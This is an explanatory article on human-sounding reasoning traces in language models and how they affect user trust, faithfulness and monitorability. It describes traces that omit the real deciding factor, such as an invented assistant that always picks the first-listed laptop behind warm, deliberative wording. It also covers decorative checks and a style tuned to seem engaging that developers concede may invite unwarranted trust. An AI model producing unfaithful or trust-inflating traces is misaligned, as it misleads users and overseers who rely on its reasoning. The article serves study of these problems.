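# Human-like reasoning traces in AI models and their effect on user trust and oversight

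## What a reasoning trace is and why it sounds human

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the text a language model generates before answering a question. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or just asked the model to think step by step. Developers then began to train models to generate such text unprompted, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* The traces of these "reasoning models" often read like a person thinking aloud.

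Take an invented case. A user writes that her flight lands at 2:20 pm, that getting out of the airport takes 50 minutes and the train another 35, and asks whether she will make a 4 pm job interview. The model generates this:

> She lands at 2:20 and needs 50 minutes to get out, so 3:00. Then 35 minutes on the train, 3:35. Hmm, wait. 2:20 plus 50 minutes is 3:10, I was wrong. So she gets there at 3:45, which is fine but a bit tight. She must be nervous. I want her to walk in feeling calm.

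It then answers that she should arrive at about 3:45, with a quarter of an hour to spare.

A reader can check that the final arithmetic is right without assuming anything about the model. The words also came before the answer, so they were available to the model when it generated the answer. A reader can conclude little else from the passage. It would take an experiment to find out whether the model would have answered 3:35 or 3:45 without the "wait", and whether something like concern for the user shaped the reply.

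A *human-like cue* is any feature of a trace that resembles a person thinking. "Hmm" and "wait" are *hesitation markers*, words that signal doubt or a pause. The passage that replaces 3:00 with 3:10 is a *self-correction*. The wish that the user feel calm is an example of *warmth*, wording that conveys care or good intentions toward the reader.

### How a model generates a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a question q and generated tokens o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, the probability of the whole output is

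P(o₁ | q) × P(o₂ | q, o₁) × P(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) × …

Once "3:10" is in the trace, it is part of the input for everything the model generates next. The model generates the answer in the same way, after a marker that closes the trace.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it into a token, which it then reads like any other text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) infer in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on tasks with a long enough series of dependent steps, the trace must serve as working memory. They add that people can usually read it, because training on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. But they don't claim that the trace is complete. Some of the relevant reasoning can stay inside the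 layers, and tokens could in principle carry meanings that no human reader would guess.

The argument also doesn't apply to easy questions. A model that can add 85 minutes to 2:20 without writing anything down may still write out the sum. A step with almost no causal effect on the answer is a *decorative step*, and it can look exactly like a step that affected the answer.

Traces grew long through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts so that they become more likely. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek described an unusually simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to continue text, and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model, which became DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the use of the right tags around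 the reasoning, but the reward put no constraint on the reasoning itself.

The training rule gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average for all attempts at the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes *every* token of a right attempt more probable, including the "hmm" before the decisive line of algebra. If a "hmm" turns up equally often in right and wrong attempts, its probability should stay about the same over many questions.

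Training lengthens traces if longer attempts are right more often. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the training formula also contributed. It divides each attempt's effect by its length, so a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens receives. This somewhat favors longer wrong answers. Removing the division stopped wrong answers from continually growing longer, which suggests that length alone is poor evidence of careful work.

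### The "aha moment"

The best-known human-like cue in the literature comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, and squares again to get a fourth-degree equation. The trace then reads: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." A line introducing a step-by-step re-evaluation follows, and the model starts over.

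DeepSeek's researchers took the passage to show a model learning "to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone". They called it an aha moment for themselves as well as the model, and said it showed that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies without being taught them. As supporting evidence, they reported that ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

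The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In the excerpt DeepSeek published, the re-evaluation begins by squaring both sides, as the first attempt did, and the text ends before any error appears. The late spike in "wait" is also hard to interpret, because at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. Longer traces have room for more of every word, so some of the spike may reflect the extra length rather than a new habit.

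A model can learn to re-examine its steps without learning to sound like a person doing so, so the human-sounding tone needs a separate explanation. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a similar training run, the model was already reflecting on and verifying its work by training step 10. Words like "check" and "verify" then became gradually more frequent, and the model never wrote that it was having an aha moment. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) draws the same distinction, citing a replication of DeepSeek's method that produced elaborate self-correction without the human-sounding tone.

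### Where the human manner comes from

Most of the human-sounding style seems to be inherited from the training text. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, and people's writing is full of second thoughts. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version from before any reinforcement learning, and found that its responses already included "Aha" and "wait". One response, about Pascal's Triangle, includes the words "awkward silence" followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

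*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to establish when models begin writing "wait", based on counts of the word in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. Eighteen of the models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model that lacked the word. Their accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy while writing it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on example reasoning traces began using the word. In OLMo-3, whose training history is public, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens at the stage when its developers added reasoning traces to the data.

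Reinforcement learning can still greatly change how often a model uses a word it already produces. In OLMo-3, one training recipe raised the rate of "wait" from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues used a different recipe on a small model they had deliberately taught to say "wait", and the word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. These comparisons cover models of at most 32 billion parameters on English-language mathematics, and most of the models differ in more than one respect. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model starts saying "wait" because it has learned to doubt.

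Developers can also use fine-tuning to make traces sound human deliberately. R1-Zero's raw output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, the company had human annotators rewrite reasoning traces in a natural, conversational first-person style. A language model then rewrote more traces to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero's traces tended to use "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1's use "I". DeepSeek's researchers describe the motive as "primarily product-driven", because users find such traces more intuitive and engaging. They concede that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust", and say that the vivid patterns mostly reflect DeepSeek's own engineering. For a later batch of examples, they asked for a conversational tone and for reasoning that starts from what users "truly need", including needs they haven't stated. A model trained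 this way would be expected to produce lines like "She must be nervous", whether or not they reflect anything in the model.

The third ingredient is that the reward doesn't depend on wording. If only the final answer counts, a human style can survive because it isn't penalized, but it can also disappear. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that when researchers added a penalty for length, the models came to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, such as leaving out an optional "that", though no one had told them to be terse. In runs without a term to hold the model near its starting point, they did so more than 98% of the time, whereas a human writer would vary with the context. The researchers speculate that rewarding correctness alone lets a model's language drift away from human communication. A human-sounding trace therefore mostly reflects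 the text a model learned from and whatever pressures acted on it afterwards.

### Who reads what

The *raw trace* is the text exactly as the model generated it. Many users never see it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold raw traces, for reasons that belong with the question of what to show, and offer a *reasoning summary*, a shorter rewriting. Google calls these "thought summaries". In Anthropic's interface for developers the visible text is always a summary when there is any text at all, and the guide to Anthropic's *extended thinking* notes that a different model writes it. A "hmm" in a summary may therefore come from the summarising model, and a "hmm" in the raw trace may never reach the user. Some products show only a *status label* such as "reflecting" or "planning". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, regard summaries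 and labels as parts of the interface, with no guarantee that they record how the model reached its answer, and worry that they make a system look more transparent than it is. (Whether even the raw trace deserves the name "thoughts" is a dispute of its own.)

Traces also have different kinds of readers. A user wants to know whether to accept an answer. An *overseer* reads a system's output to catch errors or misconduct. The overseer may be a person, such as an engineer checking a coding agent's logs, or a model, called a *monitor*. A monitor can read every trace and flag suspicious ones for blocking or review. Overseers inside the developing company can work from raw traces, so findings about users who read summaries may not apply to them.

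### Trust, reliance, faithfulness and monitorability

*Trust* is what a person reports believing about a system's reliability. A driver who tells her passenger that the satnav is nearly always right is expressing trust. Some researchers define trust more broadly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. But experiments on AI advice often measure trust by asking people.

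*Reliance* means acting on a system's answer, and experimenters measure it by whether a person accepts or rejects the answer. A driver relies on her satnav when she takes the turn it suggests. She might take the turn even if she distrusts the satnav, if she is lost and has no other guide.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this and stress that neither trust nor reliance alone is an adequate measure of it. Suppose a system gets 16 of 20 questions right and a user accepts all 20 answers. She scores 80% without having told any right answer from a wrong one. Accepting the four wrong answers is over-reliance, while rejecting a right answer would be under-reliance.

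*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reports the factors that produced the answer. If a friend says he picked a restaurant for its food, but he actually picked it because it is next door to his flat, his explanation is unfaithful even if the food is good.

*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect a given behaviour from the trace. It depends on the behaviour, just as a shop manager can spot unauthorised discounts from the till roll but not sales that the cashier never rang up. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, prefer monitorability to faithfulness because no one can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the trace with it. They measure two components: legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need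 to reach the same answer). Their scoring rules allow a trace to be fully legible yet uninformative about the answer.

How far a trace persuades and how faithful it is can come apart completely. Suppose a shopping assistant, asked to choose between two similar laptops, always picks whichever the user listed first. Swap the order and the recommendation swaps. Now imagine two traces for the same recommendation:

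> Hmm, these are close. At first I leaned toward the second for its screen. Wait, he said he travels a lot, so battery life should matter more. I want to get this right for him. The first one is the better choice.

> 2 laptop. specs same-ish. no clear win. take first in list. first.

The first trace reads like a person weighing a need, changing course and showing some care for the buyer, but it omits the one fact that decided the choice. The second is unimpressive and barely English, but it includes what the buyer most needs to know, which is that the model had no real reason to prefer either machine. A user who sees only the first trace can't discover this from its wording, but can find out in a minute by reversing the list and asking again.

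## Finding and counting the human-like cues

Researchers have to find human-like cues such as "hmm" before they can test how those cues affect an answer or a reader. This is difficult because a word like "wait" can signal doubt or refer to time spent in a queue, and because a model can correct a mistake without using any of the usual words.

### Six kinds of cue

A working classification of human-like cues needs six categories, and one sentence can contain cues from several. For example, "Wait, now I'm confused" contains both a hesitation marker and a first-person mental verb.

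| Kind of cue | Examples | Similar wording that isn't a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation marker | "hmm", "wait", "maybe" | "The average wait is six minutes" |
| Self-correction | "I was wrong", "so 6, not 5" | "The shop corrected its price" |
| First-person mental verb | "I think", "I remember" | "Newton thought" |
| Expression of confidence | "Yep, that works", "I'm sure" | "a 95% confidence interval" |
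| Sign of effort | "this is a tricky one", "let me go slowly" | "The train slows down" |
| Warmth | "I want her to feel calm" | "The patient wants to feel calm" |

Many of these cues are unrelated to doubt. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) separates words that signal a change of course, such as "wait" and "hmm", from phrases that signal the current line of reasoning is continuing, such as "I'm doing". Counting only doubt words would miss traces that sound human because they sound steady and confident.

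Length can also look like effort. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on large-scale reinforcement learning, tracked a model's responses to simple questions that it already answered correctly on the first attempt. The responses kept getting longer as training went on.

### Word lists

The easier way to count cues is to search for words on a list, which researchers often draw up with a model's help. *TrigReason* (2026), which divides work between a small reasoning model and a large one, collected 960 traces from two small models on AIME problems and used a larger model to flag the hesitant steps. The researchers then counted the most common phrases in those steps, removed by hand any that didn't consistently convey hesitation, and searched for the rest with a pattern matcher.

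Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used GPT-5 to find passages expressing doubt in reasoning models' output, then measured the share of those passages that contained each word. "Wait" appeared in 73.0%, "maybe" in 32.9%, "actually" in 12.4% and "hmm" in 8.3%. Their final list of nine words also included "check", "perhaps", "might", "seems" and "alternatively".

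*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 106 "thinking tokens" per response across 6,023 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. "Wait" made up 37% of them, or about 39 per response. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the 100 responses with the most "wait"s contained only 492 in total, or about five each. Dozens per response is not implausible in itself, since Kim and colleagues found an average of 77 in a public set of 800 example traces used for fine-tuning, but the 106 figure is unreliable without a recount.

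Ding and colleagues also found that one "wait" makes another more likely. When they inserted the word once into 100 responses that lacked it, the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Ten "wait"s in a row may therefore be closer to one burst of hesitation than to ten separate doubts, so it makes sense to record whether a trace contains a cue as well as how many times it appears.

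Word lists miss some human-like cues and count some words that aren't cues. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, listed words that often begin reflective sentences and are more common in reflective responses than in others. "Consider", "using", "like" and "we" meet both criteria, so "Consider a right triangle" counts as a human-like cue. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts a marker only if it is among the first three words of a sentence, because "wait" or "actually" in mid-sentence often has nothing to do with reconsidering. This rule excludes "guests face an average wait of six minutes" but still counts "the average wait is six minutes", where "wait" is the third word. It also would not exclude "Consider a right triangle", because "consider" is the first word.

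Corrections that contain no listed marker are harder to count. When Yu and colleagues stopped a model from generating any word on their list, it still wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem. In a similar experiment by Kim and colleagues, "hold on" and "on closer look" replaced the forbidden words. Word choice also varies with training data. Small DeepSeek models used "perhaps" much more than larger ones did on hard problems, whereas models fine-tuned on the 800 example traces, where "perhaps" is rare, mainly used "wait". A word list based on one model can therefore undercount expressions of doubt in another model's traces.

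### Annotation by a model

The alternative is to have a model read each trace and record whether, for instance, the trace revises an earlier claim. The model can detect a correction even when the trace doesn't explicitly signal it. It also makes errors, so researchers have people check a sample of its labels.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight models take only text, and seven also take images. Eight of the 15 are reasoning models, which the paper calls "thinking" models, and the other seven are comparison models, mostly from the same families. The text models answered logic questions (LogiQA2), competition maths (MATH-500) and exam questions from 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro). The image models answered visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles), maths questions with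 pictures (MathVista) and questions that require both subject knowledge and an image (MMMU). Each model answered about 350 questions per benchmark, or 300 for MathVista.

The judge was GPT-4o. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's full output, and marked each of nine behaviours as present or absent. People then checked 120 of the text models' traces and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 decisions. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for it:

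κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.902, with observed agreement of 95.1%, implies chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.951 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.902. GPT-4o and three other models agreed less on 600 maths traces, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.79 for expressions of doubt and 0.51 to 0.59 for testing alternatives.

Thinking models corrected themselves in about 21% to 55% of responses, depending on the benchmark, against 3% to 15% for comparison models. They expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, against 4% to 28%. Response length doesn't fully explain the gap. Among text models, it remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length, except in the shortest fifth. It also persisted in larger models. At 32 billion parameters, a thinking model corrected itself in 61.3% of its MathVista responses, against 11.3%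 for its comparison model.

None of the nine behaviours covers effort or warmth, and exam questions are unlikely to prompt warmth. The counts therefore do not show how often traces express care for a user.

Annotation results depend heavily on what the judge is told to look for. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also used GPT-4o, on more than a million traces, and its labels agreed well with the majority view of human annotators (κ = 0.79). They found a change of course in only 6.31% of traces. On MATH-500, they report 5% or less for DeepSeek-R1, while Nyandwi and colleagues found self-corrections in 54.6% of thinking models' responses to the same benchmark.

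The models differ, but different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Nyandwi and colleagues counted any revision of an earlier claim. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for a switch to a different strategy, and they automatically labelled a trace "no shift" if a preliminary search found no cue words. Like a word list, their annotation therefore misses shifts expressed without those cue words, and they acknowledge that it misses changes the model doesn't put into words.

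### Which behaviours go with right answers

Nyandwi and colleagues call their measure of association "behavioral lift". For a behaviour b,

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Text models were right in 71.3% of the traces with a self-correction and 58.9% of those without, so self-correction has a lift of +12.4 percentage points. The table gives each behaviour's range across the six benchmarks, followed by its lift.

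| Behaviour | Thinking models (%) | Comparison models (%) | Lift, text models | Lift, image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the right facts or framework | 39–79 | 40–74 | +80 | +54 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | 18–66 | 25–68 | +80 | +72 |
| Noting what the information can't settle | 27–57 | 22–37 | +53 | +62 |
| Tracking goals | 40–80 | 36–82 | +53 | +31 |
| Citing evidence from the question | 42–87 | 48–91 | +49 | +35 |
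| Planning | 63–91 | 39–92 | +26 | +7 |
| Self-correction | 21–55 | 3–15 | +12 | +20 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52 | 4–18 | +1 | +1 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85 | 4–28 | −14 | −16 |

The three behaviours that most distinguish thinking models rank lowest for text models and near the bottom for image models. They also most resemble a person thinking aloud.

GPT-4o judged that confidence matched the reasoning in 84.7% of the text models' right answers and 0.6% of their wrong ones. This gap looks too large, because GPT-4o was given the correct answers and so had an easy reason to call the confidence misplaced when an answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o also rarely found a match in lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning isn't (3.4%, against 95.9% for sound reasoning). That gives their result some support, but GPT-4o also decided which answers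 were lucky guesses. The true association is probably positive and smaller than 80 points. In any case, readers have to judge the reasoning before they can use this signal, because "I'm sure" looks the same whether or not the confidence is deserved.

The negative figure for uncertainty seems to reflect hard questions more than bad reasoning. To check, Nyandwi and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model generate eight traces for each of 250 maths problems, then compared traces of the same problem. In the model's thinking version, expressing uncertainty made almost no difference (+0.6 points). Kim and colleagues also found more doubt words on harder problems and in weaker models. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 75% more often than a 14-billion-parameter one. Ding and colleagues report that wrong answers contain twice as many thinking tokens as right ones, but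 this may also be because hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors.

In the thinking version of the model, traces with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without one on the same question. This advantage may shrink as models improve, since on MathVista it fell from 30 points for models with 2 billion parameters to about 6 for those with 32 billion.

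d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro appear to contradict this. In their main model, traces with a change of course were right 2.57% of the time, against 16.44% for the rest. But about five in six of those changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved, which drags the average down. On maths alone the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, still clearly worse. On cryptic crosswords they were 20.1% and 9.6%, in favour of changing course, though that difference wasn't statistically reliable. Replacing a failing strategy and fixing a slip in arithmetic are different events, and it isn't surprising that they go with different success rates.

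Models often voice doubt when their reasoning is still correct. Kim and colleagues separate corrections that follow visible evidence of an error, such as a negative angle, from those that begin with doubt alone. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of successful corrections began with doubt alone. They then sampled 80 responses per model that contained such a doubt and had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning had already gone wrong at that point. It had in only 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% to 37.3% between models. Kim and colleagues think the false alarms are worth having because some errors leave no visible sign.

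False alarms can do harm, though. Nyandwi and colleagues publish a trace in which a model looks for the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is a real number. The model correctly derives 1, but then writes, without giving a source, that the correct answer is 3. It suggests that there may be "a mistake in the problem statement" and finally answers 3.

In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers prompted a thinking model to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro maths questions fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. A prompt asking for well-matched confidence and appropriate domain knowledge raised accuracy to 62.0%. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of doubt.

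A "wait" in a reasoning trace doesn't show that the model is still undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after the model had settled on its answer.

### A trace annotated and rewritten

Suppose a user asks for the total cost of hiring tables for a birthday lunch with 45 guests. Each table seats eight and costs £12 to hire, and she adds "£30 delivery". The comparison table shows an invented six-line trace, its human-like cues, and a neutral version with the same content.

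| | Original | Cues | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I remember that tables come whole, so 45 ÷ 8 = 5.6 means 5 tables. | Mental verb | Tables come whole, so 45 ÷ 8 = 5.6 means 5 tables. |
| 2 | Five tables seat 40, which leaves 5 guests without a seat. That makes it 6 tables, not 5. | Self-correction | *Unchanged* |
| 3 | Hmm, okay, this is a fiddly one, so let me take the cost slowly. | Hesitation, effort | The next step is to work out the cost, one item at a time. |
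| 4 | 6 × £12 = £72, and £30 for delivery makes £102. | None | *Unchanged* |
| 5 | Maybe the £30 is per table, but she wrote "£30 delivery" once, so I think it covers the whole order. | Hesitation, mental verb | The £30 could be per table, but she wrote "£30 delivery" once, so it probably covers the whole order. |
| 6 | Yes, I'm confident it's £102, and I'd love her to stop worrying and enjoy the day. | Confidence, warmth | The total is £102, with high confidence, and the aim is a day she can enjoy without worrying. |

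Kim and colleagues' nine-word list matches two words here, "hmm" and "maybe". Ding and colleagues' list of common thinking tokens matches four, including "but" and "okay". Yu and colleagues' list matches eight, four of them "I". None of the three lists matches anything in line 2, the only line where the model corrects anything.

For a fair comparison between the two versions, the following must stay fixed:

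- **The steps and their order.** This includes the mistaken 5 in line 1 and the point at which the trace replaces it. A version that goes straight to 6 tables is tidier, but it also removes evidence that the model made an error.
- **The final answer.** If a test uses wrong answers as well as right ones, both versions need the same wrong answer.
- **The facts and assumptions.** The reader must still learn that the delivery charge is ambiguous and why the model reads it as a single fee.
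- **The degree of certainty, and what it applies to.** The "hmm" in line 3 can go because it isn't attached to any claim. The "maybe" in line 5 tells the reader that the total could be wrong, so the neutral version needs "could" and "probably". Likewise, "I'm confident" becomes "with high confidence" instead of disappearing.
- **Length and layout.** Otherwise a shorter neutral version would also remove a sign of effort.

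A researcher can check the rewrite by giving each version to a different person, asking them to list everything it asserts, and comparing the lists. The lists should match except on line 6, where "I'd love her to enjoy the day" asserts that the model has a wish. No neutral wording can keep that assertion while removing the warmth, so a researcher interested in warmth should vary that line separately and hold the other five constant.

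## Testing whether hesitation and self-correction affect the answer

Nyandwi and colleagues found that traces with a self-correction were right more often than others, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces with a change of strategy were right less often. Neither result shows that correcting a step or switching strategy affected the answer. A model might fix small slips mainly on problems it would have solved anyway, and switch strategy mainly on problems it would have failed. To test for an effect, researchers have stopped models from writing words like "wait", altered single steps to see whether the answer changes, and tried to detect from a model's internal state when its answer is already settled.

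### Stopping a model from writing "wait"

A model's probability for each possible next token v comes from a score z:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Researchers can *mask* a token by setting its score to minus infinity. Because exp(−∞) is zero, the model can no longer produce the token, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens rise proportionally. Suppose the next token would be "Wait" with probability 0.5, "So" with 0.3 and "Then" with 0.2. Masking "Wait" raises "So" to 0.6 and "Then" to 0.4. If a word takes several tokens, as "Alternatively" may, the software masks only the last one, and only after the model has produced the others.

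Yu and colleagues masked about 30 markers in two small reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. As a control, they masked ordinary words of similar frequency, such as "which" and "number". They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, the 2024 AIME, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were right, averaged over five runs.

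| Benchmark | Parameters | Nothing masked | Markers masked | Ordinary words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.5B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7B | 63.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5B | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B | 15.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 |

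Masking the markers raised accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. The largest fall, from 15.1% to 10.1% on the 2024 AIME, is weak evidence that a small model benefits from hesitation and self-correction on hard maths. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one and a half problems per run, and masking ordinary words lowered accuracy just as much. The rise from 63.7% to 66.0% on BIG-Bench Hard is also weak evidence about the markers, since about half of it appears when ordinary words are masked instead.

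Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to the markers, because masking the markers gave better results than masking ordinary words every time. The comparison supports a more modest claim, that these models do better without words like "wait" than without words like "which". It doesn't isolate the effect of hesitation, because their list of markers also includes words such as "I" and "we".

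The gains may also be a result of the token limit. Yu and colleagues cut every response off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model on a hard problem. Without masking, the smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and random guessing would do better. Many of its responses presumably ended without a usable answer. Since one "wait" makes another more likely, masking the word may simply have helped some traces finish within the limit.

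The experiment shows fairly clearly that a model can keep checking its work without the usual words. When GPT-5.4-mini sorted the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K responses by whether they contained any checking, masking the markers had moved almost none of them into the group without it. Yu and colleagues also tried a gentler method, asking the model in the prompt to use formal language and no conversational expressions. On the same benchmark, this removed much of the checking, and accuracy fell to 87.7%, lower than with masking. The result suggests only weakly that accuracy depends on the checking rather than the words, because the prompt changed the whole style of the response.

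d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran roughly the opposite experiment and added a hesitation. They let a model answer, then ran it again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They also measured the model's uncertainty on the first attempt by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. When entropy was high, the second attempt raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 percentage points. The model's own changes of course, by contrast, didn't reliably help even when it was uncertain. The gain can't all be credited to the word "wait", because a second attempt also gives the model more computation.

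The same researchers looked for "aha moments" under a strict definition. They counted a case only if earlier versions of the model, saved during training, consistently failed on the problem and rarely changed course on it, and if the current version succeeded more often in traces that changed course than in its traces overall. Such cases were extremely rare, and the model did not change course more often as training went on.

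### Altering one step at a time

Masking affects a whole trace at once. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much a model uses each step, treating each sentence as a step. They cut the trace off after the step, append "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model reaches with its full trace. Then they change the numbers in the step by up to 3 in either direction and record the probability again.

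If everything before the step stays intact, the change in probability is the step's *necessity* effect:

N = P(y* | context intact, step intact) − P(y* | context intact, step altered)

This can miss a step that the model does use. If the earlier lines already settle the answer, a good check changes nothing, just as a second lock makes no difference to a door that is already locked. So Zhao and colleagues also alter the numbers in all the earlier steps and ask whether the intact step can still pull the model toward y*. This is the *sufficiency* effect:

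S = P(y* | context altered, step intact) − P(y* | context altered, step altered)

The *True-Thinking Score* is half the sum of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

The signs don't matter because a mistaken step that drags the model away from y* has still affected it.

Take the hire of six tables at £12 each, with £30 for delivery. One step in the trace is "6 × £12 = £72, and £30 for delivery makes £102." Suppose the model then adds "Wait, let me check that. £72 plus £30 is £102." The altered calculation might read "7 × £14 = £71, and £33 for delivery makes £105", and the altered check "£74 plus £29 is £104". With invented probabilities for the answer £102, the scores could come out like this:

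| | Calculation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Context intact, step intact | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| Context intact, step altered | 0.35 | 0.987 |
| Necessity effect | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| Context altered, step intact | 0.70 | 0.041 |
| Context altered, step altered | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Sufficiency effect | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| **True-Thinking Score** | **0.55** | **0.002** |

The check is correct and looks careful, but when the earlier lines contain a wrong total, the model repeats that total despite the check. The step therefore counts as decorative under Zhao and colleagues' threshold, which is a score of 0.005 or less.

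On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this standard. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Larger models generally did better, but size alone doesn't fix the problem. Influential steps are also rare, with only 6.4% of steps in a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME traces scoring above 0.3.

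Most of the decorative steps are calculations, so readers have no more reason to automatically believe a trace full of equations than one full of "hmm"s. Some are self-checks. In one trace about the side of an octagon, the model gets 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute", then redoes the calculation to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

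Two further experiments suggest that the score measures something real. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces largely preserved its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces with the low-scoring half cut out. Its responses to MATH problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction *to* about 67%, or a cut of one third.)

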